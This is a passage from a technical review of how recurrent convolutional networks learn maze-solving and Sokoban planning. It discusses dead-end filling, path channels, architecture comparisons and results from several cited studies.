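These numbers are distances, and a second stage like that of Earle and colleagues can use them to trace the route. In the side branch, dead-end filling starts at the tips and works back to the junction, while the breadth-first front enters at the junction and reaches the tips last.

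Dead-end filling and breadth-first search also differ in what makes them slow. Dead-end filling is slow when the side branches are long, even if the route is short. A breadth-first front has to travel the whole route, so it takes a long time in a long winding corridor with no side branches, where dead-end filling has nothing to fill.

On mazes with loops, they can give different answers. Suppose we open the wall directly below G and fill the dead ends again:

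```
S  o  o  o  G
#  #  o  #  o
1  2  o  o  o
#  #  #  #  1
```

Two routes from the junction to G now remain, a direct one of two steps and a detour of six. Dead-end filling leaves both open because no square on a loop ever becomes a dead end. It also records no distances, so it has no basis for choosing the shorter route, whereas the breadth-first numbers can be used to choose it.

On a 33×33 maze, DT-Net's successive outputs look roughly like the first diagram. Dead ends turn negative, the negative region grows back along the corridors, and a junction changes only after all but one of its branches have filled. A positive signal also spreads from the start and the goal, unlike in the textbook procedure.

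The interference tests give mixed support. If the goal moves two steps closer to the start, the two squares behind it become a dead end, and the procedure needs only two updates to close them, which fits the quick correction Bansal and colleagues saw. The swapped states are harder to explain. In the textbook procedure a closed square stays closed, so squares closed in the other maze would permanently block the new route. DT-Net must have some way to reopen them, and the positive signal may be part of it.

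### How closely DT-Net matches the procedure

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues presented a much broader test at the AAAI conference in 2026, in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. They tested the DT-Net that Bansal and colleagues had trained and PI-Net, which Anil and co-authors published in 2022. Each has about 780,000 weights. PI-Net is an *implicit* network, meaning it uses a numerical solver to look for a state that another pass through its repeated block would leave unchanged.

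DT-Net did even better on larger mazes of the familiar kind than its designers had reported. Knutson and colleagues tested DT-Net and PI-Net on 100 mazes at each of ten sizes from 9×9 to 99×99. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved every maze. PI-Net was nearly perfect on the smaller sizes but got worse beyond 59×59.

Those mazes have no loops, so each has only one route and every correct method gives the same answer. To tell methods apart, Knutson and colleagues opened each remaining wall with a fixed probability, which they call the *percolation* value. DT-Net's accuracy dropped quickly as loops appeared, and running it for more than 30 iterations did not help. Its wrong answers still contained the loops, as in the last diagram.

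They then wrote a program for dead-end filling and compared its output with DT-Net's on 143,000 mazes with various sizes and percolation values. The two gave the same output on 98.8% of the mazes, including cases where that output was wrong. This agreement is informative because a network that measured distances would have picked out a shortest route in the looped mazes, and a network that had merely broken down would have been unlikely to produce exactly the same wrong output as the program. PI-Net agreed with the program much less often, although its answers often looked like dead-end filling with a few stretches of corridor missing.

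The comparison covers final answers only. Knutson and colleagues say that DT-Net *emulates* dead-end filling, which they distinguish from matching the procedure at every step. For step-by-step matching, they cite some evidence from a 2023 paper by Schwarzschild and co-authors. Their own measurements show one difference in the internal process, because a dead-end filling program stops changing once it has finished, while DT-Net usually does not. Bansal and colleagues had concluded that their networks also settle into a fixed state, but when Knutson and colleagues tracked DT-Net's state after 3,000 iterations, it kept alternating between two states on 79 of 100 mazes at 9×9 and on 98 of 100 at 59×59. Its answers were still correct. PI-Net always settled into a single state but made more mistakes on large mazes.

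A small change to the start square revealed a more serious mismatch. In every training maze, the start was at a dead end, with exactly one open neighbour. When Knutson and colleagues allowed more open neighbours, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 1.00 to 0.72 for DT-Net and to 0.94 for PI-Net. Dead-end filling would have solved all of these mazes, since any extra corridor from the start is just another side branch.

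Accuracy fell further as the number of squares neighbouring the start increased. Mistakes were often on the start square or right beside it, although some answers lacked large parts of the route. The share of failures stayed about the same as the mazes grew, which suggests that the failures come from how the network treats the start, not from how far it can carry a signal. The training mazes never included a start with two exits, so a rule that works only at dead ends would fit them as well as a rule for all starts, and a 3×3 kernel can express either one.

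Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failure on loops could be *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal that gave the same results as the intended one during training. The intended goal was to find the shortest route, and in the training mazes, removing every dead end always left that route.

### Adding loops to the training mazes

If training on loop-free mazes leads to dead-end filling, training on looped mazes should lead to a different method. Knutson and colleagues trained networks from scratch on 9×9 mazes, using percolation values from 0 to 0.99 in separate runs. Even very little percolation changed the outcome. In their format, a 9×9 maze is a 5×5 grid of cells with a wall or an opening between each pair of neighbours. A loop-free maze uses 24 of the 40 possible openings, leaving 16 walls. At a percolation value of 0.01, each of these walls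 has a 1% chance of being opened, so about 15% of the mazes contain a loop (1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.15).

Raising the percolation value in training from 0 to 0.01 greatly increased overall accuracy on the test mazes, especially for DT-Net. Knutson and colleagues thought the networks might have switched to a different class of algorithm. But as the training percolation value rose, the networks became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. Their answers were also less consistent in character, and the team could not match them to any algorithm.

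This is good evidence that the architecture does not determine the algorithm, since DT-Net's kernels and weight sharing were the same in every run. It also suggests that training does not reliably find the simplest local rule. Knutson and colleagues ask whether such networks learn the simplest algorithm that fits their training data, and for loop-free mazes dead-end filling is a natural candidate. But Earle and colleagues built a compact local rule by hand that also handles mazes with loops. If training had produced that rule, the networks should have kept working as the mazes grew.

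The retraining experiment compared DT-Net, IT-Net and FF-Net. Knutson and colleagues used IT-Net, a simpler implicit network based on DT-Net, because PI-Net's code was hard to adapt for training. FF-Net, the baseline, is an ordinary convolutional network with 30 layers. Each layer has its own weights, and the total is 8.9 million, more than ten times as many as in DT-Net. FF-Net can't run for longer on a harder maze, so its reach is fixed too.

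DT-Net and IT-Net generalised about equally well, despite their different designs and training methods. Knutson and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the training mazes matters more than the choice of model. This conclusion covers only a narrow range of models, since both networks repeat a shared convolutional block and receive the maze again at each pass. But when trained only on loop-free mazes, IT-Net did better on looped mazes than DT-Net or FF-Net, while DT-Net solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly. The method a network learns can therefore depend on how it runs and trains, even when the training mazes and local kernels are the same.

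This kind of architecture can also solve mazes with loops. *MazeNet* (2024) applies the architecture and progressive training of Bansal and colleagues to a harder task, the *Steiner tree* problem, in which the network has to join several marked squares using the shortest total length of corridor. The mazes contain loops because some of their walls are removed at random. Dead-end filling would leave those loops in the answer, but *MazeNet* reports that its network solves the mazes accurately, so the network must be using some other method.

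### Teaching a search strategy directly

All the networks so far were trained only on the finished route, so they had to find their own method. *Intermediate supervision* instead shows a network the steps of a chosen algorithm. This approach seemed somewhat promising because, in the insideness experiments of Villalobos and colleagues, a network that failed to learn the flood from final answers did learn it when training supplied the correct state after each update.

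*When Intermediate Supervision Doesn't Help*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, describes training recurrent convolutional networks to follow several systematic search strategies modelled on classical algorithms. The networks reproduced those strategies on test mazes. The same kind of architecture can therefore carry out different search procedures, and training can determine which one it uses.

The taught networks nevertheless generalised worse in every test than networks trained only on finished routes. On mazes with a different topology, or pattern of connections, their performance collapsed whichever strategy they had learned. The study concludes that this kind of explicit guidance did not teach principles that transfer, and suggests that forcing a network to produce readable steps may limit its flexibility.

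The result also suggests that pictures of spreading activity on mazes like those in training are not enough to show that a network has learned a search algorithm. These networks showed the steps of a recognisable search on such mazes, and a researcher who looked only at those could reasonably have concluded that they had learned the algorithm. But breadth-first search, for example, works on any maze, however its passages connect, so a network that reproduces its steps on one kind of maze but fails on another has learned something narrower.

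## Which parts of the Sokoban planner does the architecture not supply?

Taufeeque and colleagues partly reverse-engineered a trained Sokoban network, a DRC(3,3), by looking for its learned rule in the weights. An earlier version of their paper, *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), gives many of the details. They divide the planner into components, so we can ask where each one came from.

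Disabling a component can show that the network uses it, but not whether it came from the architecture or from training. A better test is whether the same network could have used another local rule with different weights. If almost any weights would produce the component, the architecture supplies it. If the same kernels could implement other rules, training must have selected this one, perhaps because the architecture or the puzzle made it easier to learn.

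### The planner as a local rule

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of the network's hidden state, 32 in each layer, and classified 59 as *path channels*, which represent future moves. For example, a box-right channel is strongly active on squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right.

Let R(s) be the activity of such a channel on square s, and let L, U and D be the same for left, up and down. The real network has gates and several channels per direction, but in simplified form the next value of R(s) depends on

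a · R(square to the left) + a′ · R(square to the right) + b · (U and D nearby) − c · [L(s) + U(s) + D(s)] − stop(s).

The first term extends a path forward, so a box that moves right from one square can move right again from the next. The second term extends a path backward, from a square the box must cross to the square before it. The third lets a path turn a corner, and its weight b is smaller than a and a′. The fourth makes the directions on a square compete. The last is a penalty at walls, targets and other places where a path should end.

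Convolution guarantees that every term comes from s or nearby squares and that the same weights apply everywhere, but it doesn't determine the values of those weights. With a′ = 0, paths would grow only forward from boxes, and with c = 0, several directions could stay active on one square. Kernels of the same 3×3 size could implement either version.

### What convolution supplies

Activity spreads in short steps because the kernels are small, so training isn't needed to explain it. Weight sharing makes the network use the same extension rule across the whole board, apart from edge effects and the board-wide summaries.

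The architecture also explains why the agent extends several paths at once. Bush and colleagues found that their agent extends several routes within a single tick, whereas standard planning algorithms extend one position at a time. They point out that convolution makes this possible, but also suggest that the agent learned to do it to plan more efficiently. The second explanation seems unnecessary, because a kernel that extends one path extends every similar path on the board in the same update. The network would need extra machinery to extend them one at a time.

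The architecture favours storing the plan square by square but does not require this. A square's new values depend on nearby values, so information about a square is easiest to use if the network stores it near that square. Bush and colleagues found that probes reading a single square of the network's state predicted planned moves nearly as well as probes reading a 3×3 patch, whereas the larger patch helped a great deal when the probes read the raw board.

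Editing the stored plan at individual squares also changed what the agent did. In levels where one box had a short and a long route, the researchers weakened the plan along the short route and added a push towards the long one. When they edited the top layer, the agent solved 81% of these levels by the long route, compared with 4% when the edits used random vectors.

In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, about three quarters of the channels are shifted relative to the board, usually by one square. This may be partly because the layers that process the image have 4×4 kernels, which have no central square.

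### Channels for directions

A local rule can find routes without channels for directions. Earle and colleagues' hand-coded maze solver records when the flood reached each square, and comparing these times between neighbouring squares gives the direction of the route. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a trained network that instead spreads positive and negative marks through the corridors.

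Sokoban gives a network more reason to store directions, because the agent must stand on the side of a box opposite the direction of the push, and the network's output is a choice between four directions. The puzzle therefore probably favours a directional code more than convolution does. The network has three channels for pushing boxes up, six for down, five for left and six for right. This imbalance looks like a product of training rather than architecture, since a kernel doesn't favour any direction before training.

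The network also has short-term channels, which represent roughly the next 10 moves, and long-term channels, which represent moves up to about 50 steps ahead. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the plan for the second box moves from a long-term channel to a short-term one once the first box has crossed. Flood fill doesn't need separate channels, because it marks each square only once.

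Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels hold the plan by erasing the channels' memory. At each step, they replaced the values in a group of channels with those the network would compute from the previous observation alone, starting from an empty state. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The number of channels erased doesn't fully explain this difference, since erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

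This is good evidence that the path channels carry information the agent needs later. It is weaker evidence that they represent individual directions, because 29 of the 59 channels combine two or more. In a more specific test, editing the box and agent channels for individual directions made the agent take a different, preselected move 88% of the time across 10,000 game positions.

### Growth from both ends and around corners

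The layers that process the image start the plan by activating squares a short way ahead of each box and squares that lead into each target. The extension kernels then lengthen these plan fragments until they meet.

Extending the route from one end would also work, but growing it from both ends is faster. If each front advances one square per update, two fronts can cover a 20-square route in about 10 updates. The second front adds no time because convolution updates all squares together. Speed matters in Sokoban because the agent may ruin a level if it moves before its plan is ready.

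Bush and colleagues attribute the two-way growth to the puzzle, which they call especially suitable for it because boxes and targets are obvious places to start. This seems right, but the architecture also helps, because the extra front takes so little extra computation. Taufeeque and colleagues found both forward and backward extension in the kernels, which is stronger evidence than seeing two fronts in a plot.

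Paths also tend to extend towards boxes and targets instead of in every direction, though only when the box and target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. A local kernel applied identically at every square could just as easily spread activity in all directions, and Taufeeque and colleagues do not yet know what makes the paths extend selectively.

The network needs turn kernels because it learned in training to use separate channels for different directions. A path stored in a box-right channel can continue downward only if some kernel connects that channel to a box-down channel. In flood fill, a mark has no direction, so the front turns corners without special weights.

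The straight kernels have larger weights than the turn kernels, so a path usually continues straight and turns only when it can go no further. The architecture does not require this difference, since the same kernels could hold equal weights. The bias towards straight paths may suit Sokoban, because the agent has to walk around a box to change the direction of a push, but no experiment has tested this explanation.

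### Competition between directions

The weights between the short-term path channels mostly make each direction suppress the others on the same square. A small initial advantage then grows until one direction remains. The long-term channels are not part of this competition, so they can hold a later plan without interfering with the next push.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the kernels connecting the box-down and box-right channels on a level where a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Normally, only one route stayed active after the first few moves. When they removed the kernels, both did. This shows what the connections do in that level, but not how many ordinary levels depend on them.

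Local propagation does not require competition between routes. In Earle and colleagues' network, the floods cover everything before the network picks out a route. A Sokoban network could also keep several routes active and select one in its output layer, although conflicting directions on one square would make the selection harder.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same network, reported no evidence that the network held several plans at once or compared their values. The later analysis of the weights showed that the network does compare directions on individual squares. That may be why earlier probes for the value of a whole plan missed the comparison.

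The agent can also stick to a route after a better one appears. In five hand-made levels, Bush and colleagues removed a wall partway through play, which opened a shorter route for a box. The agent switched to the new route in three levels but kept its old plan in the other two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent may treat some plans as finished. Five chosen examples can't establish the cause, but spreading activity that recomputed every route from the current board should have found all five shortcuts.

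### How failed paths disappear

If a path suppresses its alternatives and then reaches a wall, something has to weaken it so that another path can grow. Flood fill doesn't have this problem because its paths don't compete. In this network, walls produce negative activity in the path channels, and the extension kernels carry this activity back along the failed path.

In one 20×20 level, for example, a path growing backward from the target reached a square where it could continue upward or turn left. It went up because the straight kernels are stronger, and later ran into a wall. Negative activity from the wall then spread back along the path and weakened it at the junction. The left branch grew and eventually met the path coming from the box.

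Taufeeque and colleagues then forced the activity at the wall to be positive. The path that had failed now survived, and the network tried to connect the two ends straight through the wall. They repeated the intervention across 512 levels, on cases where a path had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activity. Making that activity positive prevented the weakening in 85% of cases for long-term channels and 49% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure partly to competition, which also produces negative values in the short-term channels.

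This mechanism comes partly from the architecture and partly from training. Before any nonlinear function acts, a convolution treats positive and negative values alike, so a kernel that extends a path will also extend a negative value. The functions in this ConvLSTM also allow values to stay negative. Once training had produced kernels that extend paths in both directions, those kernels could therefore also carry negative activity back. Training still had to produce strong enough negative activity at the obstacles. The architecture would also have allowed a rule that stopped at walls and left the failed path unchanged.

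The agent also abandons routes for reasons other than walls. In several examples from Bush and colleagues, it first planned to push a box through a short corridor, then chose a longer route because it could not have reached the side of the box from which it needed to push. In others, it planned to push two boxes to one target, then sent one of them elsewhere. Negative activity spreading back from walls does not explain how the network detects these problems. Convolution alone can't explain it either, because the problems depend on the rules of Sokoban.

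### Other training runs

These components might have appeared by chance in the one network that Taufeeque and colleagues reverse-engineered. They are fairly confident that other DRC(3,3) networks trained on Sokoban work in the same way, because separately trained networks perform about as well and also benefit from extra thinking time. This evidence is indirect, since different mechanisms could produce the same performance. The plans that Bush and colleagues read from their own network are more direct evidence, because they also grow square by square from both boxes and targets. But those plans don't show whether the same kernels produce the turns, the competition and the pruning.

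Even if every training run produced the same components, we could not tell whether the architecture or the training was responsible, because the networks share an architecture, a puzzle and much of their training method. We would see the same result if either convolution or Sokoban strongly favoured these components.

Changes during a single training run are more informative. Bush and colleagues tested their own agent after every million steps for the first 50 million. As its plans became easier to read, it also gained more from extra thinking time. The kernel size and weight sharing did not change during training, so they were not sufficient by themselves to produce a useful plan.

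### Why the agent usually takes the shorter route

Training penalised every move, which favours short routes. The network generally chooses the route that connects first, and this is usually the shorter one because paths grow in short steps. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels do not represent the length of each route for comparison.

To separate a route's length from the time it takes to connect, researchers started the network with two partly built routes in its state. One was 13 squares long and the other 7, but each needed two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer route, which arrived with stronger activity because its last stretch was straight. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one still needed two, the network chose the shorter one.

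This partly supports the architectural explanation, because a preference that looks like careful optimisation comes largely from the limited speed of propagation, and the network doesn't need a separate way to count moves. But speed alone doesn't choose a route, since a flood also reaches nearby squares first and then goes on to mark all the others. Training gave this network both the competition that turns an early connection into a decision and the straight kernels that affect which path connects first.

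### Why the same kernels fail on larger boards

Weight sharing lets the network apply its extension rule to a board of any size, but the rule may fail over long distances. Taufeeque and colleagues tested the network on simple zigzag levels that can be made arbitrarily large. It solved them up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 onwards, however much thinking time it had. Extra time should have helped if the network had only needed more updates to carry information farther.

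The later analysis found the reason in a 40×40 version of the level used to study pruning, where activity in the path channels faded as the path grew. If, for illustration, each square received 90% of the activity of the one before it, only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, would remain after 20 squares. A path rarely has to extend that far on a small training board, so training puts little pressure on the network to prevent the loss.

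Multiplying the weights of the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2 made the paths last longer. The network then solved the 40×40 level and zigzags up to 25×25. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop, pruning stopped working, and activity elsewhere changed chaotically. Stronger propagation probably preserves bad paths along with good ones, so it has to be strong enough to extend paths but weak enough to allow pruning.

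Scaling the kernels was a small change compared with the increase in board size, which suggests that much of the learned rule transfers once its strength is right. Weight sharing makes that transfer possible. But DT-Net, which also repeats small shared kernels, solved mazes far larger than its training mazes without such scaling, so how far activity spreads depends on the rule and strengths learned in training. The scaling experiment does not isolate the effect of the extension kernels, because it also changed other kernels that act on the hidden state. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well.

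### The components by origin

The table separates evidence that the network uses a component from evidence about where the component came from. Asterisks mark inferences about origin that go beyond what the two research groups established.

| Component | Likely origin | Evidence that the network uses it | Evidence for the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in short steps | Architecture | Strong | Strong; follows from kernel size |
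| Same extension rule everywhere | Architecture | Strong | Strong; follows from weight sharing |
| Several paths growing at once | Architecture, once an extension rule exists* | Moderate; selected examples | Strong; follows from simultaneous updates |
| Plan stored square by square | Favoured by architecture* | Strong; probes and edits | Moderate; other storage is possible |
| Channels for directions | Training, favoured by the puzzle* | Strong; memory and editing tests | Moderate; maze solvers can work without them |
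| Growth from boxes and targets | Training, favoured by the puzzle and made cheap by convolution* | Moderate; visible in kernels and plans | Moderate; either end alone could work |
| Turn kernels | Training, as a consequence of direction channels* | Moderate; visible in the weights | Moderate for the need, weak for their lower strength |
| Negative activity that prunes paths | Training supplies the signal and architecture helps carry it* | Strong for long-term channels, mixed for short-term ones | Moderate; a rule could stop at walls without pruning |
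| Competition between directions | Training* | Moderate; removal tested on a constructed level | Moderate; local rules can work without it |
| Preference for shorter routes | Propagation speed and learned competition* | Moderate; tested on a constructed level | Moderate; the longer route can win |
| Range on large boards | Weight sharing permits it, training limits it* | Strong; failures and partial repair | Moderate; scaling changed many kernels |

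## What happens when the architecture or the puzzle is changed?

To find out whether the architecture or the puzzle produces the spreading, we need experiments that change only one of them. Researchers have run several, but mostly to find out which network scores best.

A network can have spatial weight sharing, recurrence, both, or neither. A DRC has both. A *ResNet* is a stack of convolutional blocks, each of which adds its result to its input. It shares kernels over space but has different weights in every block. A *flat LSTM* is recurrent but keeps its memory as a single list of numbers, with no map of the board. A dense network has neither property. The table also includes some path-finding networks discussed later in this section.

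| | Recurrent | Not recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Same kernel at every square | DRC, DT-Net, value iteration networks, gated path planning networks | ResNets, ordinary convolutional networks, a value iteration network with separate weights in each layer |
| No sharing between squares | Flat LSTM (not local either), Hyper-VIN (local, but not a clean test) | Dense networks (not local either), local networks on other tasks only |

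The evidence is weakest in the table's bottom row because researchers who removed weight sharing usually removed locality too. A network could keep locality without weight sharing by using a 3×3 window around each square and giving every square its own weights, but neither cell in the bottom row includes a clean test of that design on a planning task.

### Scores in Sokoban

Guez and colleagues compared DRC(3,3) with other networks on the easiest set of Sokoban levels. The table shows the percentage of unseen levels each network solved after 20 million and 1 billion steps of play.

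| Network | Weights (millions) | 20 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 2.0 | 80 | 99 |
| ResNet | 52.6 | 14 | 96 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 2.1 | 25 | 92 |
| Flat LSTM | 2.2 | 5 | 74 |
| Value iteration network | 0.06 | 12 | 56 |

The ordinary convolutional network did much better than the flat LSTM, even though only the LSTM is recurrent. So a convolutional map of the board seems to matter more than recurrence on this puzzle. DRC has both and learned far faster than either network, although its final lead over the ResNet was only three percentage points.

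The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the networks also differ in size. A dense layer compresses the 3,200 values that describe the board into 200 before they reach the flat LSTM, and each LSTM layer has a memory of 200 values, compared with 3,200 in a DRC layer. The flat LSTM's low score could therefore come from lost detail as much as from the lack of convolutional kernels. The ResNet had about 26 times as many weights as DRC, and the value iteration network had about 1/33 as many.

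The models were also tuned differently. Guez and colleagues tuned the general training settings for DRC on Sokoban. They picked the best of several ResNet designs, and for the value iteration network they tried 102 combinations of settings and averaged the five best runs. The value iteration network's small size may have held it back, but a lack of tuning does not explain its poor result.

These easy levels may also require very little spreading. To select harder levels, Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick per move, and erased its memory before every move. It still solved about 95% of the easy levels. From the kernel sizes they list, each square's value in that network depends on a patch of the board less than five squares wide, and only the dense output layer combines the squares. Activity spreading across the board therefore can't explain this score,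 and we can't infer from the 92% and 96% in the table whether those networks build plans by spreading.

The medium levels are a better test because this network failed to solve them in ten attempts. On these levels, DRC gained about 5% from extra thinking time, while a flat LSTM showed no such gain. This fits the idea that the convolutional state supports a calculation that more updates can continue. However, the flat LSTM had only one layer and one tick per move, so it was also weaker in other ways.

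Guez and colleagues also varied the number of layers and ticks while keeping nine updates per move. DRC(1,9) repeats one layer nine times, and DRC(9,1) runs nine different layers once each. DRC(1,9) did worse than DRC(3,3), perhaps because it has no more weights than DRC(1,1). DRC(9,1) learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) but ended up about as good on the easy levels and better on the medium ones, at 94% against 91.5%. Repetition within a move therefore speeds up learning but isn't needed for a high score.

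The number of updates seems to matter more. After training on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on unseen levels than on training levels, and DRC(1,1) did 33.5 points worse. When the researchers raised the number of boxes from four to seven, DRC(3,3)'s performance fell by 3.5% and DRC(1,1)'s by 18.5%. DRC(3,3) also has about 300,000 more weights, so the extra updates may not be the whole reason, but a network that only memorised more would not be expected to generalise better.

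### Plans in networks with less recurrence

Bush and colleagues developed a method to detect the plan itself, because a score can't show whether a plan grows across the board. They defined two concepts for each square: the direction in which a box will next leave it, and the direction from which the agent will next enter it. Each concept has five possible values, the four directions and "never". They then used a linear probe to try to predict the value from the 32 numbers that the network stores for the square. Such a probe has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to compute a plan itself.

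If the probe succeeds, the decoded values for all the squares form a map of the plan. The researchers watch how this map changes from tick to tick, and then edit it. For example, to make the network represent "a box will leave this square to the right", they add the probe's weights for that value to the square's state and check whether the agent acts accordingly.

In the researchers' main agent, a DRC(3,3), edits to the agent's route made it take a chosen detour in 90 to 99% of test levels, depending on the layer. Random vectors of similar size did so in about 30%. In some examples, the network still formed plans for the boxes after the researchers had removed the agent from the level. We would expect this if the box plans grow from boxes and targets by a rule that mostly ignores the agent's position.

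The appendices apply the same method to a DRC(1,9) and a DRC(9,1), each trained for 100 million steps. The DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of unseen levels, and five idle moves at the start let it solve only 0.8% more of the medium levels. Its state still contained a readable plan for each square, which became more accurate with more ticks. Editing the plan changed the agent's behaviour, more reliably for its own route than for the boxes.

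The DRC(9,1) solved 94.2% of unseen levels and gained 5.3% from the idle moves. Its plans were clearly readable only in the later layers, with box plans in layers 6 to 8 and plans for the agent's movement in layers 8 and 9. It also needed more moves than the other two agents to settle on a plan. This agent never repeats a layer within a move, but it is still recurrent because it carries its memory from one move to the next.

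The most useful comparison is a ResNet with no recurrence, and so no memory between moves. It has 24 blocks of two convolutions each and no pooling, so it can't broadcast a summary of the board as DRC does. As in DRC, single-square probes could decode a plan, and the plan improved from block to block. Probe accuracy peaked near block 10 for box plans and near block 16 for plans of the agent's own movement. In one example, the plan grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, much as in DRC.

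If the ResNet's kernels are 3×3, as DRC's are, information can cross the 8×8 board within four blocks. The box plans kept improving for more than twice that many blocks, so the time information takes to arrive cannot alone explain the gradual improvement. The same is true of the maze networks that went on improving after their reach covered the maze.

The ResNet's plans grew without recurrence, which is evidence against recurrence as the cause of the spreading. Like all three DRC agents, the ResNet has a long series of convolutional layers, each of which updates a map of the board. This agrees with the maze results, in which networks with separate weights in every layer solved as many mazes of the training size as recurrent networks did. Recurrence seems to affect how many weights a network needs and whether it can use extra time more than it affects whether plans grow gradually.

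But each ResNet block also adds its result to its input, which could favour gradual growth because a partial plan survives by default and later blocks only have to correct it. DRC's memory similarly keeps old values unless its gates remove them. A convolutional network that didn't carry values forward in this way might build its plan differently, or form the whole plan in its last few layers. The evidence is also preliminary, with pictures of plans forming in only four levels, and two of those plans were still unsuccessful at block 10.

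The ResNet's layers also seem to specialise, with box plans developing first and the agent's route later. DRC(3,3) runs the same layers at every tick, so they can't easily specialise in one stage of the work. Convolution and depth can produce growing plans in both networks, but recurrence probably influences how the network divides the work over time.

### Networks with the spreading built in

In some networks the designers chose the spreading calculation themselves. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, built a network around *value iteration*, a classical planning algorithm. It gives each state s a value V(s), the total reward that the best plan could collect from there, with later rewards counting for less. Starting from a guess, it repeatedly computes

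new V(s) = max over actions a of [R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)].

Here R is the immediate reward, P is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and γ is a discount factor below 1. On a grid, an action leads only to a neighbouring square, so a 3×3 kernel can compute the sum. A value iteration network (VIN) therefore uses one convolution with a channel for each action, takes the largest value across the channels at each square, and feeds the result back into the convolution.

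Take a corridor of five squares with the goal at the right-hand end. Let the goal be worth 1, all other squares give no reward, and γ be 0.9. If all the values start at zero and the plan ends at the goal, the first four updates give:

```
update 1:   0     0     0     0     1
update 2:   0     0     0     0.90  1
update 3:   0     0     0.81  0.90  1
update 4:   0     0.73  0.81  0.90  1
```

A front moves away from the goal at one square per update, and an agent behind it can reach the goal by always moving to the neighbour with the highest value. The architecture already has the right form for the steps of this method, so training didn't discover them, though it does have to find suitable rewards and kernels.

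Walls are hard to handle because the network applies the same kernel at every square, so it can't block a move in one place and allow it in another. The trained network instead assigns walls a large negative reward, so that no good route passes through them.

Tamar and colleagues trained the network on correct moves in grids with random obstacles. On new 28×28 grids, it reached the goal in 97% of cases, compared with 74.2% for a network with five convolutional layers. They also tested a version in which each update had its own kernel, which removes recurrence but keeps spatial weight sharing. This lowered success on 16×16 grids from 99.3% to 95.6%, and from 98.2% to 91.9% with a fifth of the training data. Recurrence therefore helped, particularly when data were scarce, but the network still solved most grids without it.

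*Gated Path Planning Networks* (Lee, Parisotto and colleagues, 2018) replaced the VIN's maximum over actions with the gated update of an ordinary LSTM, to test whether closely imitating value iteration was necessary. The network kept its shared kernel and repeated updates but could now learn some other rule. On 15×15 mazes, many of them with loops, it found a shortest path from 99.2% of starting squares, compared with 93.9% for the VIN.

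The VIN trailed the gated network by more when training data were scarce, which is when a stronger architectural bias like the VIN's usually helps most. With 10,000 training mazes, the gated network scored 97.8% and the VIN 90.3%. With 100,000, they scored 99.9% and 97.3%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of training the VIN may outweigh any benefit from its design. The VIN's accuracy often fluctuated during training, while the gated network's was more stable. So gradient descent may not easily learn a planning algorithm even when the architecture matches it.

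Guez and colleagues saw a different pattern with reinforcement learning on 32×32 grids. The VIN learned faster at first because of its built-in algorithm, solving 80% after a million steps compared with DRC's 30%. After ten million steps, the VIN solved 97% and DRC 99%. In Sokoban this algorithm helped the VIN little, perhaps because one value per square suits a single moving object better than four boxes that can block one another.

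Lee and colleagues also trained the gated networks with different kernel sizes and numbers of updates, which lets us separate the size of each step from the number of steps. The table shows the percentage of starting squares from which the networks found a shortest path, in mazes where the agent moves in four directions.

| Updates | 3×3 kernel | 7×7 kernel | 11×11 kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.2 | 90.8 | 93.0 |
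| 10 | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.7 |
| 20 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| 30 | 97.6 | 99.0 | 98.8 |

No two squares of a 15×15 maze are more than 14 rows or columns apart. With five updates, a 3×3 kernel has a reach of only 5 squares, so its low score is expected. An 11×11 kernel has a reach of 25 after five updates and can cover the maze in three. Its accuracy still rose from 93.0% to 99.2% when the number of updates increased from 5 to 20, so the network again used more updates than it needed to cover the maze.

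Networks with the largest kernel did as well with 10 updates as networks with the smallest kernel did with 30. If training strongly favored one-square steps, we would not expect larger kernels to help this much. It seems that networks take short steps partly because engineers give them small kernels, and take longer steps when they can. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy but didn't examine the activity inside the networks, so it could still spread one square at a time even with a large kernel.

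Each square in the gated network is unlikely to first collect a copy of the whole maze, because the convolution passes only one number to each square's LSTM at every update. A square therefore receives twenty numbers over twenty updates, while the maze has 225 squares. The network is more likely to combine partial results along the way than to send the raw layout to every square.

### Local kernels that differ between squares

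Lee and colleagues came closest to testing unshared local kernels with a VIN variant they call Hyper-VIN. It keeps the VIN's 3×3 window but uses a different kernel at each square, so it can represent the walls exactly and run true value iteration. In the four-direction mazes, it found shortest paths from 75.1% of starting squares on average, compared with 85.8% for an ordinary VIN under the same conditions. Its results also varied more between runs.

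This suggests that sharing makes training easier, even when the shared kernel fits the problem less well. Training also failed again to find a simple local algorithm that the architecture could express. But Hyper-VIN uses a second network to predict the kernels from the maze instead of learning one for each square directly, so the same square can have different kernels in different mazes. The poor result could be because that second network is hard to train.

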